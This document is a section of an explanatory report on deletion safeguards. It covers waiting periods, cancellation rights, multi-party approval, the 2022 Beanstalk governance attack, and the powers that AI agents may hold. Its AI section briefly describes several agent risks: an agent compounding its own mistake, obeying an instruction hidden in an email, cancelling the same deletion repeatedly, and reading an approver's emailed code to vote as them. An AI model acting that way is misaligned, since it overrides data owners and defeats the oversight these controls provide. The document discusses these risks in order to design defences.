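A company can combine the two approaches. For example, it might let no one waive the first seven days of a 30-day wait, but let two of five approvers waive the rest. This would suit keys and backups, which a thief can delete in seconds and which seldom need an emergency purge. It would not suit bulky files such as the pumping station's camera recordings. Someone had soft-deleted those only a few days before they had to be purged, so a seven-day lock would have blocked the purge that kept the pumps running.

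| Arrangement | Who can act | What one stolen credential achieves | If the right people are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS keys | holders of each permission; full administrators hold both | a scheduled deletion, with at least 7 days to cancel it | a mistaken purge goes ahead |
| Google Cloud keys with split roles | one person disables, another destroys | an outage, or the scheduled destruction of a disabled key | no new deletion starts |
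| AWS multi-party approval | a set number of approvers | nothing, if it takes two or more votes | nobody can use the recovery route |
| Azure Resource Guard | backup administrator, with the security administrator's consent | deletion of live data, but not of the protected backups | the protection stays on |
| S3 governance mode | anyone with the bypass permission | an immediate purge, if the credential has that permission | files stay until the lock ends |
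| S3 compliance mode | nobody | no early purge, unless the thief can delete the account | files stay until the lock ends |
| Azure purge protection | nobody | a soft deletion, recoverable for 7 to 90 days | a mistaken purge goes ahead when the period ends |

### How people can abuse an easy cancel

Keeping data a little longer can do harm, which weakens the case for easy cancelling. An employee who is about to join a competitor, for example, might cancel the deletion of old customer records to copy them. The system should therefore tell the requester and the data's owner about every cancellation, and ask whoever cancelled for a written reason. They can give it an hour later, so that writing it doesn't delay saving the data.

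An intruder may cancel a deletion to keep a way in, such as a forgotten account they have been using. Cancelling achieves little if the account comes back disabled, as AWS's keys do, and enabling it requires a different permission.

Nobody should be able to cancel the removal of their own access. OpenZeppelin publishes software that blockchain projects use to vote on changes and delay them. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* warns of a "proposer fight", in which people with the power to cancel any operation use it to cancel their own removal.

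Repeated cancellations can block a deletion for months if each one restarts the wait. In the earlier time budget for an erasure request, the 14-day wait ended on day 19 and the company confirmed the erasure on day 25. If someone cancels on day 18 and the privacy team immediately requests the deletion again, the new wait ends on day 32 and the confirmation goes out on day 38, ten days late. OpenZeppelin describes blocking approved changes this way as a denial-of-service attack.

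For a verified erasure request, a cancellation should only pause the wait. The time budget has three spare days, so someone other than the objector has to settle the objection within that time. A company with a data-protection officer, whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint, can ask them for advice on the dispute. The officer's job under the GDPR is to advise and monitor, so a named manager should decide and record the reason for rejecting any advice.

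An attacker can use up a limit on repeated cancellations by requesting the deletion again. If an owner may cancel the same deletion only twice, they can't stop the third request. Once the limit is reached, a second person should decide whether the deletion goes ahead, and the purge should stay on hold until they do. But a verified erasure request should go ahead if nobody decides before the legal deadline, unless a legal hold covers the data.

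### Beanstalk, April 2022

A 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a blockchain service, shows the risk of letting someone acquire emergency powers too quickly. Beanstalk issues a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. At the time, people who deposited money with Beanstalk could vote on changes to its software, including changes that moved the deposits. Changes normally took effect only after voting closed, but an emergency route let a change take effect during voting once the proposal was a day old and had two thirds of the votes.

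The attacker submitted one proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves and another to donate $250,000 of its currency to Ukraine, according to gmhacker.eth in *Hack Analysis*. A day later, on 17 April, they took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion, a kind of loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. In that transaction the attacker deposited the money, received votes in return, triggered the emergency route, took the funds and repaid the loan. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts their share of the votes at 80%.

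Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the amount stolen at about $77 million. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, puts the total damage at about $182 million. Much of the difference was Beanstalk's own currency, which its developers destroyed after the attack.

Beanstalk had a one-day wait, but it started when the proposal was made, not when the votes were cast. During that day the attacker had far fewer than two thirds of the votes, so the proposal may not have looked urgent. Once the votes were cast, nobody had any time to object. The developers could pause Beanstalk, and did so after the theft.

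Maker, a lending service, had dealt with a similar weakness two years earlier. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) warned Maker on 7 February 2020 that an attacker could take over its votes, and later that flash loans increased the risk. On 21 February Maker switched on a 24-hour delay. This delay was as long as Beanstalk's but came after the vote, so other people had a day to react to the result.

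Emergency authority must therefore not be obtainable faster than others can object. If A is the time between someone gaining the authority and the purge, the rule is

A > D + R

Here D and R are the detection and response times of the people who can object. At Beanstalk, A was practically zero.

An intruder in a deletion system could break this rule by adding themselves to the list of approvers at 02:00 and approving a purge at 02:01. A new approver's vote should not count until the other approvers have had time to notice the appointment, perhaps a week. The rule also affects the suggestion to start the pumping station's one-hour wait at the request instead of the approval, because the approval could then arrive in the last minute, as Beanstalk's votes did. Starting the wait at the request is acceptable only if the recordings' owner gets a call when it starts and can cancel before anyone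 has approved.

### A guardian who can cancel but not act

After the attack, Beanstalk replaced its voting system with a wallet that needs several people's signatures. A less drastic remedy is a guardian, who can cancel a change but can't make one. OpenZeppelin's software includes a guardian role that can cancel a proposal at any stage. Compound's pause guardian had a similar but narrower power.

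Someone who steals a guardian's credentials can block changes but can't take money or destroy data. At Beanstalk, a guardian would have had a day to read the proposal that gave away the deposits, and could have stopped it without any votes. But the guardian would still have had to notice the danger. The developers could also have intervened that day.

For deletions, the guardian should be someone who can't request them, such as a security team. In OpenZeppelin's delay system, the people who propose operations also receive the power to cancel them. This helps someone who regrets a request, but it doesn't help against an attacker who made one. Other people need a way to remove a guardian who blocks everything. The guardian should not be able to cancel that removal, and the removal should take at least as long as the longest wait on any deletion. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the guardian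 and then delete the data.

### What AI agents may do

The case for giving an AI agent one of these powers is strongest for cancelling its own deletions. In three of the four 2026 incidents compared earlier, the agent told its user what it had deleted. With a waiting period and permission to cancel, it might have undone the mistake within seconds. Abdelwahab warns, however, that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. The operator should therefore keep the power to cancel too, and the log should show both the request and the cancellation.

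Letting an agent cancel other people's deletions is more contentious. An agent that monitors servers at night might find that one needs a key that is pending deletion, and cancel the deletion before anyone wakes up. The same agent might follow an instruction hidden in an email and preserve records that their owner wants deleted. It could also cancel the same deletion hundreds of times. A reasonable compromise is to let it cancel each deletion once and leave any later objection to a person. It should have no power over verified erasure requests or the removal of its own credentials.

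Existing products mostly don't let agents approve anything. Snowflake does not accept service users (accounts for software) as approvers, and Railway's own agent leaves destructive operations for a user to review. The best argument for giving software a role in approvals comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated checker stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If software reviews requests so much better than tired people do, it seems unreasonable to ignore its results.

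But an agent without the power to approve can still screen requests for a shorter wait and reject the bad ones before they reach a person. A wrong rejection causes a delay, which is less serious than the data loss a wrong approval can cause. At the pumping station even a delay would be harmful, so the approvers should be able to overrule the agent if they record why.

Whether a second AI counts as a second person depends partly on how often the two AIs make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 11% of bad requests, as Anthropic's checker does. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.2% of bad requests get past both. That rises to 5.5% if the second misses half of what the first misses, and to 11% if it misses all of it. Two copies of one model that read the same misleading file probably make nearly the same mistakes. People share blind spots too, as Atlassian's reviewers did, but two people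 from different teams usually know different things.

A second person also stops anyone from acting alone. A second AI usually doesn't, because an engineer who writes the instructions for both agents can make them agree. An agent is a better safeguard if another department runs it, with its own credentials and with instructions the engineer can't change. But it is safer to use that agent in addition to a second person until somebody has measured how often such pairs of agents fail together.

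An agent that manages an approver's inbox can read the six-digit code AWS sends there, so it may also be able to vote as that person. An emailed code is therefore no substitute for the separate phone or security key suggested earlier.

### Powers in a small firm and a large one

A firm of eight people can't find five independent approvers. It can instead require approval from both its owner and an outside IT adviser, and protect its keys and backups with locks that nobody can lift. Someone who works alone has no second approver, so a short lock that nobody can lift is their best protection against a stolen password.

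In the table, cancelling a verified erasure request only pauses it, and nobody can cancel the removal of their own access. Any change that shortens the standard wait takes effect only after the old wait has passed.

| Firm | Role | Request a deletion | Cancel one | Shorten or waive a wait | Reduce the standard wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | staff | their own data | yes | no | no |
| small | engineer | yes | yes | may request | may request |
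| small | owner | yes | yes | approves the engineer's requests | approves the engineer's requests |
| small | outside IT adviser | no | yes | approves the owner's requests, or the engineer's if the owner is away | approves the owner's requests |
| small | AI agent | yes, with the full wait | once per deletion | no | no |
| large | staff who use the data | their own data | yes | no | no |
| large | engineers on call | yes | yes | may request | no |
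| large | system administrators | yes | yes | may request | may request |
| large | security team, as guardian | no | yes | may block | may block |
| large | five approvers from different teams | no | yes | any two may approve | any two may approve |
| large | privacy team | verified erasure requests | yes | may request | no |
| large | data-protection officer | no | advises on disputes | advises | advises |
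| large | AI agent | yes, with the full wait | once per deletion | may reject, not approve | no |
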